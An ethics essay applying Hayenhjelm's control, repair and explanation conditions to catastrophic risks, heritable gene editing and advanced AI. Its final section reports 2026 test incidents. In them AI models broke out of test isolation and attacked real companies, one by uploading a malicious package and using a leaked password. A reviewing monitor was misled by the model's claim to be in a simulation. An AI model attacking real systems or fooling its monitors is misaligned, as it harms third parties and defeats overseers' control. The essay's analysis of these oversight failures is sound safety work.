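Our case fails the first two of Gardiner's conditions, because we know the probability, and 400 extra lives a year matter a great deal. So Gardiner's version of the worst-case rule doesn't apply, although the simple version favours B. Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the choice too easy, because many rules agree where those conditions hold, and such cases don't show which rule to follow in harder ones.

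Hansson has an example in which two cautious rules lead to opposite choices. A lake may be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink there. Let the death of the lake count as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. Maximin picks the option whose worst result is least bad. If we add the iron and the lake dies anyway, the result is −17, so under maximin we should leave the lake alone. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available result is smallest. Leaving the lake alone could make us 7 worse off, if the iron would have worked, while adding the iron could make us at most 5 worse off, so under minimax regret we should add it.

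Munthe (2017), in *Precaution and Ethics*, asks instead how much we should be willing to accept for the sake of precaution. This includes the direct costs, any new risks and the benefits we give up, so choosing B means accepting the loss of 400 lives a year. He thinks it is plausible to give possible harms more weight than equally large benefits. A coin toss for €1 and one for €10,000 both have an expected value of zero, but most people see an important difference between them.

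Munthe also thinks a risk should weigh more when there is a good enough alternative. Suppose we count each possible death in the disaster twice if A is the only remedy, and five times if B is available too. Without B, A is worth 1,000 − 200 = 800, and we should use it. With B, A is worth only 1,000 − 500 = 500, and we should choose B. These weights are invented, and Munthe doesn't supply real ones. But the idea explains why a gamble that makes sense for desperate people may be irresponsible for people already doing well.

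### Rights and thresholds

The figures for A don't include who is in danger, and we can't apply a theory of rights without knowing this. If A threatens one city of a million people, each resident has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of dying in the disaster. If it could kill any million of the world's eight billion people, each person's chance is 1 in 80 million. A rule that nobody may face more than a one-in-a-million risk would forbid the first version of A and allow the second, although the disaster is equally large and likely in both.

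McCarthy holds that we have a right against every risk, but that good enough reasons can override it. This avoids the threshold, but we still have to judge whether the lives A saves are a good enough reason, and the answer may depend on whether B is available.

John Oberdiek explains the right differently. According to Steigleder, he thinks risks take away some of our safe options, as hidden traps around us would even if we never stepped into one. Steigleder thinks the danger is what matters, not the loss of options. He objects that a toxin may harm only people with a certain trait, in which case it takes no safe option from anyone else, and that fenced roadworks limit where we can walk without wronging us.

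Steigleder generally permits some risks because banning them would restrict people too much. He calls these F-risks, for "freedom". A could kill a million people, so it is a W-risk, for "well-being", and needs a special justification.

A might be justified as part of a practice that protects everyone it endangers better than the alternatives would. Suppose the million people at risk are also the people who benefit. Each year A gives each of them a 10 in 10,000 chance of being saved and a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in the disaster, while B gives each a 6 in 10,000 chance of being saved. A then protects each of them better. If the people A saves live somewhere else, it endangers one group to help another, and Steigleder wouldn't allow that as a permanent practice.

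His theory is also good evidence for the charge of redundancy. In 2012 he already used control and compensation to decide which risks people may impose, and he holds that a driver who stops paying attention loses the general permission to drive. So neither condition is a new test. Hayenhjelm's explanation condition adds more, because it requires the person who took the risk to answer to the people harmed.

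### Technology as an experiment on society

The closest alternative to the three conditions comes from engineering ethics. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Introducing such a technology is in effect an experiment on society, so he adapts the rules for experiments on people.

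Van de Poel starts from four principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy and be just. He then sorts the articles of three research codes under them. The codes are the Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners; the Helsinki Declaration on medical research; and the Common Rule, the American federal regulations on research with human subjects. Where a medical rule doesn't suit technology, he writes a new rule to address the concern behind it. This gives sixteen conditions. The last column gives the nearest of Hayenhjelm's conditions, a match that van de Poel doesn't make.

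| van de Poel's condition, in brief | Main root | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Try other reasonable ways of learning first | Nuremberg | Explanation |
| 2. Monitor the effects, with respect for privacy | Helsinki, Common Rule | Control |
| 3. Be able and willing to adapt or stop | Nuremberg, Helsinki | Control |
| 4. Contain risks as far as is reasonable | All three codes | Control |
| 5. Scale up deliberately | Karl Popper on piecemeal reform | Control |
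| 6. Stay flexible and avoid lock-in | Collingridge | Control |
| 7. Don't undermine resilience | Aaron Wildavsky on unexpected risks | Control, repair |
| 8. Have reason to expect social benefits | Nuremberg | Explanation |
| 9. Divide responsibilities clearly | Nuremberg and Helsinki, on competent research | Control |
| 10. Inform the people involved | All three codes | Explanation |
| 11. Get democratically legitimate approval | Informed consent, ethics committees | Explanation |
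| 12. Give those people influence over the experiment | Informed consent | Explanation |
| 13. Let them withdraw | Nuremberg, Helsinki | Explanation |
| 14. Protect or spare vulnerable people | Helsinki, Common Rule | Explanation |
| 15. Share hazards and benefits fairly | Helsinki | Explanation |
| 16. Make harm reversible, or else compensate for it | Helsinki | Repair |

All three codes also require a favourable balance of benefits and risks. Van de Poel leaves this out because weighing benefits against risks requires fairly accurate knowledge of both, which is usually missing for an experimental technology. He asks only that it be reasonable to expect some benefit to society. He also replaces individual consent, which would give every person a veto, with collective approval. Conditions 12 to 16 are partly meant to stop a majority from sacrificing a minority.

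His list contains nearly everything in the control condition, in more usable detail. It also covers fairness and the right to withdraw, which Hayenhjelm leaves readers to work out from the idea of an acceptable answer. People receive information, a vote and some influence before and during the experiment, and compensation if it harms them, but if something goes wrong, nobody has to explain to them afterwards why it seemed right to go ahead. Hayenhjelm also argues that such duties belong together because the person who takes the risk will be responsible for the result.

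In our case, the third, fourth and sixteenth conditions count against A. But van de Poel offers his list as a framework for argument, not a checklist, and stronger moral reasons can override any condition on it. Saving 400 more people a year might be such a reason.

### Two versions of option A

Two hypothetical technologies both fit the description of A. One is a dam that supplies clean water to the valley below. Cracks would usually show weeks before it burst, the operators can lower the water level, and the people of the valley drink the water and voted for the dam. The other is an engineered microbe that cleans polluted rivers. It spreads by itself, nobody can recall it, and if it turned lethal it would mostly kill people in countries where nobody had heard of the plan. If both save 1,000 lives a year with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, each has an expected value of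 900 lives, and maximin rejects both.

The control condition requires us to ask who is watching the dam, how much warning they would get, and what they could do with it. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is right only as long as someone keeps inspecting the dam. A defender of expected value can reasonably object that the figure already takes these safeguards into account, so we would be counting the inspectors twice. But if a later government dismisses the inspectors and the yearly risk rises above 1 in 2,500, A becomes worse than B even on expected value. Even if the inspections continue, the chance of disaster over a century is about 1 percent, and most of the people who will have to prevent it haven't started work yet.

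Neither version meets the repair condition, since nobody can repair a million deaths, but it still matters what would be left. If the insurer, the hospitals and the only people who speak the valley's language are all below the dam, a single flood would destroy both the means of helping survivors and a language that nobody could replace. With a fund in another city and a hospital on higher ground, survivors could at least get money and treatment. An expected value calculation can include these losses too, but only if someone has thought to look for them.

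The explanation condition turns mainly on who benefits, who had a say, and why the country didn't choose B. "You drank the water and voted for the dam" is a fair start to an answer for the people in the valley. The country has no comparable answer for the people the microbe might kill. The families of the 400 people a year who would die under B may also ask why the country passed over A.

The conditions distinguish the dam from the microbe, which the numbers alone don't. They distinguish the dam from B less clearly. Hayenhjelm argues that the country should not risk an irreparable loss unless it has solid grounds for an exception. Saving 400 lives a year among the same people who bear the danger may or may not be solid enough grounds.

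### When nobody knows the probability

Suppose now that scientists agree that A could cause the disaster, but can't say how likely it is.

| Standard | Chance known to be 1 in 10,000 | Chance unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | A | No advice without an estimate |
| Weak precaution | Don't wait for proof | Don't wait for proof |
| Strong precaution | Against A, and perhaps against B | The same |
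| Maximin | B | B |
| Gardiner's limited maximin | Doesn't apply | B, but only if 400 extra lives matter little |
| Munthe's weighting | B if disaster deaths count more than fourfold | Decide first whether to wait for better evidence |
| Limit on each person's risk | Depends on who is in danger | No advice without an estimate |
| Steigleder's rights | A needs special justification | The same |
| van de Poel's framework | Strong reasons against A | The same |
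| Control, repair, explanation | A needs solid grounds | The same |

The best reply in defence of expected value is that people are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities. Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) that the probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, and that we have to work with experts' rough judgements whenever doing nothing is itself a choice. For A, the experts only have to judge whether the yearly chance is above or below 1 in 2,500.

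Even that can be impossible. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. Engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned for the official inquiry estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. If experts disagreed as widely about A, its value would be 990 lives a year at the lower risk and −9,000 at the higher one.

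Another suggestion is to treat outcomes as equally likely when we have no information. For A, this would mean a 50 percent chance of disaster every year, which nobody believes. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating real uncertainty as if it were a casino game with known odds.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two ways to defend precaution using decision theory. One is to assume unfavourable probabilities when we can't assign precise ones. If experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, we would act on 1 in 100 and choose B. This is much more moderate than maximin, because we could still choose A if the estimates ranged only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000. The other way is to give worse outcomes extra weight even when we know the probabilities.

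Steel also argues from history that regulators have often acted too late, with grave results, while most supposed cases of excessive precaution led to no regulation or to mild rules that were easy to reverse. If he is right, a rule that leans towards caution corrects an existing bias. Martin Peterson, however, has argued that precaution as a decision rule conflicts with reasonable requirements of rational choice, and *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends his proofs to cases where probabilities are unknown or values can't be compared.

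### Duties without a measure

Hayenhjelm's conditions avoid some of this dispute because they impose duties that we can check without a forecast. On the day the dam opens, anyone can find out whether it has inspectors, whether the operators can lower the water, whether there is a compensation fund and whether the valley's residents voted. Most of van de Poel's conditions can be checked this way too, but Hayenhjelm gives more attention to who will be there after a disaster to do the repairs and answer to the survivors.

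The conditions are harder to apply when we ask how much protection is enough. A dam that might burst once in a century needs more inspectors and a larger fund than one that might burst once in a million years. We can check that a fund exists without knowing the probability of a burst, but we can't tell whether the money would be better spent on a stronger wall. To decide that, we need at least a rough estimate of the probability, which means using expected value again.

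The conditions also contain no rule for weighing benefits. If B saved 999 lives a year, hardly anyone would defend A, and if B saved only five, rejecting A would be very hard to explain to the other 995. The benefits clearly affect whether an answer is acceptable, but the explanation condition doesn't set how much weight they should get. A country could use the conditions to rule out the microbe and demand better safeguards for the dam, then compare the remaining options by expected value, perhaps with extra weight on disasters. It would still face a hard choice between the dam and B, but a favourable total would no longer obscure the fact that nobody could shut a technology down.

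Hayenhjelm's limit to reasonably relevant outcomes is also vague. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths is surely relevant and a 1 in 10 trillion chance probably isn't, but she gives no way to find the cutoff between them. Defenders of precaution have the same problem. Hopster notes that they too require a minimum of plausibility, so that people don't have to guard against every catastrophe anyone can imagine. Price's rule of thumb is that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before we can ignore it. He admits that if tiny probabilities matter, someone could block almost any project by describing a big enough disaster, and that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm.

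## Heritable gene editing as a test of the three conditions

Hayenhjelm tests her conditions on heritable gene editing, in which doctors would change the DNA of an embryo, or of the egg or sperm that forms it, and then start a pregnancy. An embryo begins as a single cell, and every later cell gets a copy of its DNA, including the cells that become eggs or sperm. A change made early enough can therefore reach the whole body, and the person may pass it on. Gene therapy after birth changes only some of a patient's cells, such as those in the blood or liver, so patients it has helped can still pass the disease to their children (KSL, *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*).

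### How an edit can go wrong

The best-known editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, uses a short guide molecule to find a chosen stretch of DNA and an enzyme to cut both strands there. The cell rejoins the ends, often losing or adding a few letters, which can disable a gene. Newer tools called base editors nick only one strand and change a single letter.

Editing can fail in three main ways:

- **Off-target edits** are changes elsewhere in the DNA, usually at a place that resembles the target.
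- **Unwanted on-target edits** happen at the right place but change the wrong thing, for instance by deleting a long stretch or altering a neighbouring letter.
- **Mosaicism** means that only some of the embryo's cells carry the intended edit.

In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared CRISPR-Cas9 with base editing in research embryos at Columbia University. In 23 samples from embryos cut with CRISPR-Cas9, they found 119 chromosome breaks, 25 of them at the target sites. The targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 samples from base-edited embryos. But when they tested the cells of nine embryos separately, seven of the embryos were mosaic. One reason is that a day after fertilisation the embryo has already copied its chromosomes, so the editor has to change four copies of a gene instead of two.

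That early version of the study, from June, reported no large deletions after base editing. By the time *Nature* published the work in September, the team had found changes at additional sites and some large deletions, though far fewer than with CRISPR-Cas9. According to Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*, some experiments succeeded in every cell, but the pattern of errors was unpredictable. Dieter Egli, who led the study, concluded that it is "currently not possible" to edit embryos for patients safely.

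A clinic can't solve this by testing each embryo and discarding the bad ones, because testing every cell would destroy the embryo. Bower, Orsi and colleagues (2026), in *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*, found no lost chromosome material in 23 biopsies from base-edited embryos. But the editor changed the intended DNA letter without also changing a neighbouring one in only 2 of 12 embryos. The neighbouring change happened to be harmless. They also warn that the biopsied cells, which come from the layer that forms the placenta, may not match the rest of the embryo.

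### The 2015 summit and the edited twins

In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit on gene editing said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with heritable editing until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was broad public agreement. The safety requirement mainly concerns control and repair, while the requirement for public agreement fits the answerability condition, though a majority can agree to something unfair to the people it affects.

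In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR to disable *CCR5*, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection at conception by washing the sperm. The edit was meant to protect the girls later in life, when they could also protect themselves by ordinary means.

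The editing didn't work as planned. Some people resist HIV because both copies of their *CCR5* gene naturally lack the same 32 DNA letters. Neither twin got that deletion. One had new changes in both copies, whose effects nobody had studied, and the other kept a normal copy and so probably had little or no protection. The data also suggested that the embryos were mosaic, meaning that their cells didn't all carry the same edits. He Jiankui started the pregnancy anyway, and a third edited child was later born from another pregnancy.

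Scientists objected to He Jiankui's work, saying that the technology was too new and that the change amounted to enhancement (Mullin, 2025, *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*). He served three years in prison for "illegal medical practices". Hayenhjelm thinks he was condemned mainly because he defied scientific consensus, professional codes and regulations, which is largely a failure of control. His failure to meet the explanation condition seems at least as bad. The girls could ask why he exposed them to unknown dangers to prevent an infection they could easily have avoided, and it is hard to think of a good reply.

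### Can anyone stay in control of an inherited change?

Hayenhjelm sees three difficulties for the control condition. The effects may appear after the people who decided on the edit are gone. Genes often have several functions, so an edit that prevents one cancer may cause another, and some side effects may appear only late in life or in the next generation. Editing may also change society in ways that nobody can control, for example by creating a genetically enhanced elite.

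An edit can be passed on without getting out of control. If a person with one edited copy of a gene has two children with someone who doesn't have the edit, each child has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it. On average, there will be one carrier in the next generation and, if carriers keep having two children with non-carriers, one in each generation after that. If both of the first person's copies were edited, the average will be two. The number of carriers grows quickly only if clinics keep editing embryos, which a regulator can stop. In this respect, an edited embryo is much less dangerous than a mosquito with a gene designed to spread.

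Monitoring is harder because edited people and their children would be entitled to refuse the lifelong examinations doctors would want, having never agreed to take part. If an edit turned out to cause cancer at fifty, carriers might already have grandchildren. The authorities could warn carriers and offer them tests, but it would be wrong to forbid them to have children, even though that would be the most direct way to stop the harm.

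The task may also grow for later generations because, as Hayenhjelm points out, large changes to human DNA could leave people vulnerable if the natural environment changed rapidly.

### Does the control condition forbid any first use?

If control requires knowing the effects, and doctors can learn the effects only by editing people's genes, nobody could responsibly go first. Hayenhjelm accepts that it is hard to understand the effects fully without trying. She thinks people can sometimes explore the unknown responsibly, but only within limits.

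The problem is less circular than it looks, because what the new version of the gene will do and what damage the editing may cause are separate unknowns. If doctors change a disease-causing mutation to the version that most people have, we already know from billions of people what that version does. In the Columbia study, one of the two edits copied a natural variant that eases sickle cell disease, while the other isn't known to occur in anyone, although other natural mutations have a similar effect.

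The effects of even common natural variants can be hard to determine. In June 2019, two researchers reported that people with the natural deletion in both copies of *CCR5* were 21 percent more likely to die before age 76. They retracted the paper within months because of an error in the genetic data. Scientists know far less about a variant that exists in a single child.

Researchers can study damage from the editing itself in animals and in embryos that they don't implant. But some child would still have to be the first to receive a given edit, and a small trial could easily miss rare harms. If an edit harmed one child in ten, a trial with 20 children would have about an 88 percent chance of including at least one harmed child. If it harmed one in a hundred, the chance would be only 18 percent. Harms that appear in middle age would take half a century to detect, so a developer who waited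 for all the evidence could not move beyond the first trial for decades.

The condition therefore allows a first use, but only in very few cases. It would require an edit that restores a well-understood version of a gene, laboratory work that has already made errors rare and predictable, and a lasting arrangement for following up the children. No current tool meets the second requirement.

### What could doctors put right?

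Hayenhjelm considers several remedies for a harmful edit. Gene therapy after birth might correct it in the person. Doctors might remove it from the next generation by editing their embryos. If neither works, money or other help might compensate for a harm that isn't too serious.

Therapy after birth has become more plausible since she wrote. In 2025, doctors treated a baby who had a potentially lethal genetic disorder with a base editor made for that patient alone, and The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes the baby as cured. *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism* reports that a single infusion of a base editor switched off a liver gene in monkeys almost completely for at least eight months. But the liver is unusually easy for an editor to reach. A later correction can't rebuild an organ that formed wrongly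 before birth, and in a mosaic child different cells may need different corrections.

The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that new molecular methods of reversing edits undermine the case for prohibiting heritable gene editing, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026). If the methods work, they would weaken the objection that an error will burden a family forever. They would help the first edited person less, because that person might learn of the error only after becoming ill. Editing a descendant's embryo to remove the error would also carry the risks of editing again.

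Social harms may be harder to repair than medical ones. Once employers and schools had adjusted to an enhanced class, closing the clinics wouldn't make people equal again. Hayenhjelm also considers the end of humanity as a kind, which would probably be a loss. Transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human limits, might call it a gain if something better replaced us, but she doubts that it could be a gain for *us*.

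### What edited people and others could ask

The explanation condition rules out edits that aren't for the child's own good. Hayenhjelm mentions donor siblings, children conceived partly so that their tissue can treat a sick brother or sister. Such a child may be dearly loved, but an edit made only to improve the tissue match would expose the child to danger for a sibling's benefit, before the child could have any say.

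She also thinks people with disabilities would deserve a better answer than that nobody had considered how editing might affect them. If a condition becomes rare, those who still have it may find fewer specialists, less research, and less sympathy from people who think their parents should have prevented it. These possible harms are a reason to ask disabled people which conditions they would want prevented, since many deaf people, for example, don't regard deafness as a disease. But they hardly justify letting babies die of a disease that doctors could safely prevent.

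The non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit raised about future generations, makes it hard to justify an edited person's own complaint about the edit. Suppose a couple would not have had a child without editing, and their daughter is healthy except for a heart defect that the edit caused. If her life is worth living, the edit hasn't made her worse off, because she wouldn't exist without it. The same may be true of many edited people, since a different choice about fertility treatment would have brought together a different egg and sperm.

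As with buried nuclear waste, this doesn't excuse carelessness. If the embryo already existed and the parents would have used it anyway, the daughter can compare her life with the one she would have had without the defect. Even if she owes her existence to the edit, she can ask why the clinic ignored a known fault. Parfit suggested that when the same number of people will live whatever we choose, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. By this standard, a couple who could have had a healthy child by a safer method had a strong reason to use it, even though that child would have been someone else.

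The difficulty is more serious for the repair condition. Under Nozick's test of full compensation, the clinic would owe the daughter nothing for her heart, because she is already no worse off than if it had never acted. The condition needs another baseline here, such as the health that the clinic was aiming for and could have achieved with proper care. The clinic would then have to pay for her treatment, but not for every misfortune in a life it helped to begin.

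### Asking why nobody prevented the disease

A child born with a severe inherited disease may ask why their parents did not edit the gene that causes it. Hayenhjelm allows that responsibility could require parents to edit an embryo, especially once the practice is accepted, because leaving a gene unedited can also cause suffering.

In 2026, nobody can make heritable edits to embryos safely, which is a good reason not to try. Most parents at risk of passing on a genetic disease can instead make several embryos and have a clinic test them for it. If both parents carry one copy of a recessive mutation, which causes disease only in people with two copies, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of being affected. The chance that all five of five embryos are affected is (1/4)^5, or about 0.1 percent. If one parent has a single copy of a mutation that causes disease by itself, each embryo has a one-in-two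 chance, and the chance that all five are affected is (1/2)^5, or about 3 percent.

Editing is needed only when a couple cannot have an unaffected embryo, for example because both parents have the same recessive disease. Such couples are rare but may become more common as treatment lets more patients grow up and have children. They could adopt or use donated eggs or sperm, so editing would mainly serve their wish for a healthy child who is genetically related to both of them. That wish is serious but weaker than a sick child's need for treatment, and parents who chose not to take the risk could defend their choice.

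### How much does a limit to disease help?

Hayenhjelm thinks most of the irreparable social risks come from enhancement, and that people would avoid many of them by editing only to prevent disease or increase resistance to it. Medical edits would still carry risks that are irreversible for the edited person, and making the edits safe enough might take trials over several generations.

Her limit is too permissive because it would allow edits meant to increase resistance to disease, which is what He Jiankui was attempting. Whether an edit is acceptable depends more on how well people understand it, and whether there is a safer way to achieve the same thing, than on whether it counts as medical.

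| Purpose of the edit | Control | Repair | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a severe mutation when no unaffected embryo is possible | Known gene, but unpredictable editing | Many injuries permanent | Good, if editing becomes safe enough |
| Resist an avoidable infection | Side effects less well known | Many injuries permanent | Poor, because there are safer ways |
| Raise intelligence | Many genes, and effects on society | Social harm may be permanent too | Very poor |

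Limiting editing to the first row removes most of the social objections but leaves the technical ones. Someone still has to enforce the limit, and a clinic that has learned to correct one gene will find it easier to change another.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

Three organisations, including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, called in May 2025 for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They appeal mainly to the conditions of control and repair, arguing that the technology isn't safe and that its consequences could be irreversible. Ten years might be enough to make the editing more predictable, but not to find out how edited people fare in middle age.

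Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson put more weight on oversight. In *JAMA*, they call for scientific and ethical standards backed by credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). International rules matter because companies can move abroad. Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, promises "responsible advancement" and says it is still doing preclinical research, but Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* reports that the company has looked for sites abroad, including in the United Arab Emirates.

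American rules forbid editing embryos that could become babies, and the Food and Drug Administration can't review trials of it. This blocks lawful use in the United States, but it also prevents the regulator from setting conditions for a company that goes elsewhere. China has made it a crime to implant edited embryos. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew the section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates raised concerns. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes a public dialogue that followed in October 2026 on whether the practice could ever become acceptable and what safeguards it would need. Such a consultation serves the explanation condition if the people most affected can change the result.

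The companies rely mostly on explanation, because they can point to families who want to spare their children a disease. Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that she wanted her first embryo-editing company, later called Manhattan Genomics, to work "in the light, with transparency". Her new company, Origin Genomics, aims to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*). Openness lets other people check a company's reasons, but those reasons may still be bad. Some supporters of the technology also hope to influence traits such as intelligence, which would be much harder to justify to an edited child.

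The companies have a weaker case on control and repair. 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, says that Preventive raised nearly $30 million, while two other start-ups closed within a year. Bootstrap Bio couldn't raise more money, and Manhattan Genomics broke up after a dispute between its founders and returned its capital to investors. Neither had announced a scientific breakthrough, but if either had already produced an edited child, someone else would have had to pay for decades of check-ups and treatment. A country that ever licenses the practice should therefore require companies to put money for this care into a fund they can't withdraw from, and should make a public body responsible for the child into old age.

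## Advanced AI: can the risks be controlled and the harm repaired?

Hayenhjelm's conditions apply to advanced AI, although her chapter does not discuss it. They cover any deliberate act that introduces a new source of harm, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems openly say they are doing that. Clinics would edit embryos one at a time and would know who the children were, whereas an AI company can offer the same system to hundreds of millions of people within days, so a fault in it reaches all of them at about the same time.

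### Training, hosting and publishing

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. Training a model, offering it as a service and publishing its weights each impose different risks.

A model can do damage even before anyone outside the company can use it, because developers now train and test models as agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs and using networks. Someone might also steal the weights.

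When a company hosts a model, users send requests to the company's computers, so the company can watch for misuse, block a user, change the model or withdraw it. A hosted model can also disappear quickly, as happened in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks because of American export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

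Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, run the model on their own computers and train it further, which can remove its safeguards. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can publish a warning or a better version, but it can't delete the copies.

| Act | Who can watch? | Can the developer stop it? | What can't it take back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | The developer | Yes, if the model is properly isolated | Damage done during tests, or a stolen copy |
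| Hosting | The developer | Yes | What users have already made or learned |
| Publishing weights | Nobody sees every use | No | The model itself |

There are good reasons to publish a model's weights. Outside researchers can study the model, and users can keep their data private without depending on a company that might cut them off. Publishing a weak model also adds little danger if equally capable ones are already available. The control condition therefore allows some publication, but it requires developers to look for dangers first, including what other people could train the model to do. Looking for these dangers gets harder as models become more capable.

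Hosting a model instead of releasing its weights may only delay the spread of its dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A company that offers a dangerous ability only through a hosted service may therefore have about half a year before someone else publishes a model with the same ability. Rivals can shorten that time by training their own models on a hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, as the programmer Simon Willison notes, but says it has never advocated a ban on open weights.

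### The test incidents of 2026

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. In each test, the model had to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests wrongly and left the connection open.

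Claude Mythos 5 behaved most worryingly. It registered an account with PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. It kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped when it realised its surroundings were real. When Anthropic re-ran that model from earlier points in the test, it usually carried on attacking, so stopping may have been luck.

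Other organisations had similar accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Agents that the AI Security Institute had deliberately connected to the internet also took action against real people.

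These cases are a good test of the four things that control requires, though they don't show that AI systems have permanently escaped human control. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to hide what they did. It also thinks the behaviour in these cases is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack.

Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave it no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The fourth incident happened in January, but the company did not discover it until August. It had searched about 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. If the runs were independent, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including such a run. The real chance was probably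 lower, because four of the six runs were repeats of the same test.

Anthropic uses one model to review the records of another, but this monitoring had its own weakness. When Anthropic tried it on the Mythos 5 incident, the reviewer flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written claim to be in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the reviewer flagged about 50 percent. Kroes's warning about Chernobyl applies here too, since a safeguard should depend as little as possible on the thing it guards against. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

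**Changing course in time.** The test runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so anyone watching would have had time to stop them. Anthropic has since added monitors that can halt a run, and says they reliably catch this sort of behaviour. The filters in its public products would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely, but the testers had switched them off, as is normal in tests of what models can do. That left isolation from the internet as the main protection, and one wrong setting removed it.

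Developers can overrule their own safety measures for commercial reasons. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and taught one of them to accept failure when a task was impossible within the rules. It released the other, which scored slightly worse on safety tests but was much more usable according to employees. Anthropic now calls leaving out that training a mistake. Nobody had clear evidence at the time, and a small difference in test scores is easy to dismiss under commercial pressure to release a model.

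Anthropic expects testing to become harder as models improve, partly because they may recognise a test and behave better during it. Hayenhjelm worries about this sort of growing task. In a simulation of the PyPI case, however, two newer models took a severely harmful action in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement, but the newer models' failure rate would still be alarming in a lift or an aeroplane.

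### What developers can do

Developers have several ways to keep or regain control. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest tests after an incident of its own. It then restricted internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the tests, and by October it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This is the kind of correction at T2 that the control condition requires, though live monitoring from the start would have been better.

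Companies can also release a hosted model in stages, first to a few testers and then to everyone. As with a new drug, a small first stage can easily miss a rare harm. If a model does something seriously harmful once in a million conversations, a billion conversations will include about 1,000 cases. The company therefore has to keep monitoring the model after the full release and be willing to withdraw it.

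The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they test for catastrophic risks and what they will do if a model is dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require these frameworks by law. A framework can set a stopping point in advance, such as a test result that would prevent release until better safeguards exist. But if the company writes the framework, runs the test and can revise the rules, the stopping point holds only as long as the company chooses to keep it.

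Governments can provide firmer authority, as the 2026 suspensions showed. But Fortune describes those decisions as having few rules and little transparency. That makes them hard for developers to plan around, and it means officials can approve models, as well as stop them, for unclear reasons.

### Slowing down

The hardest problem for control may be speed. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments. If a model could build a better model, which then built a better one still, AI might advance faster than anyone could check. Researchers call this cycle recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control over AI systems.

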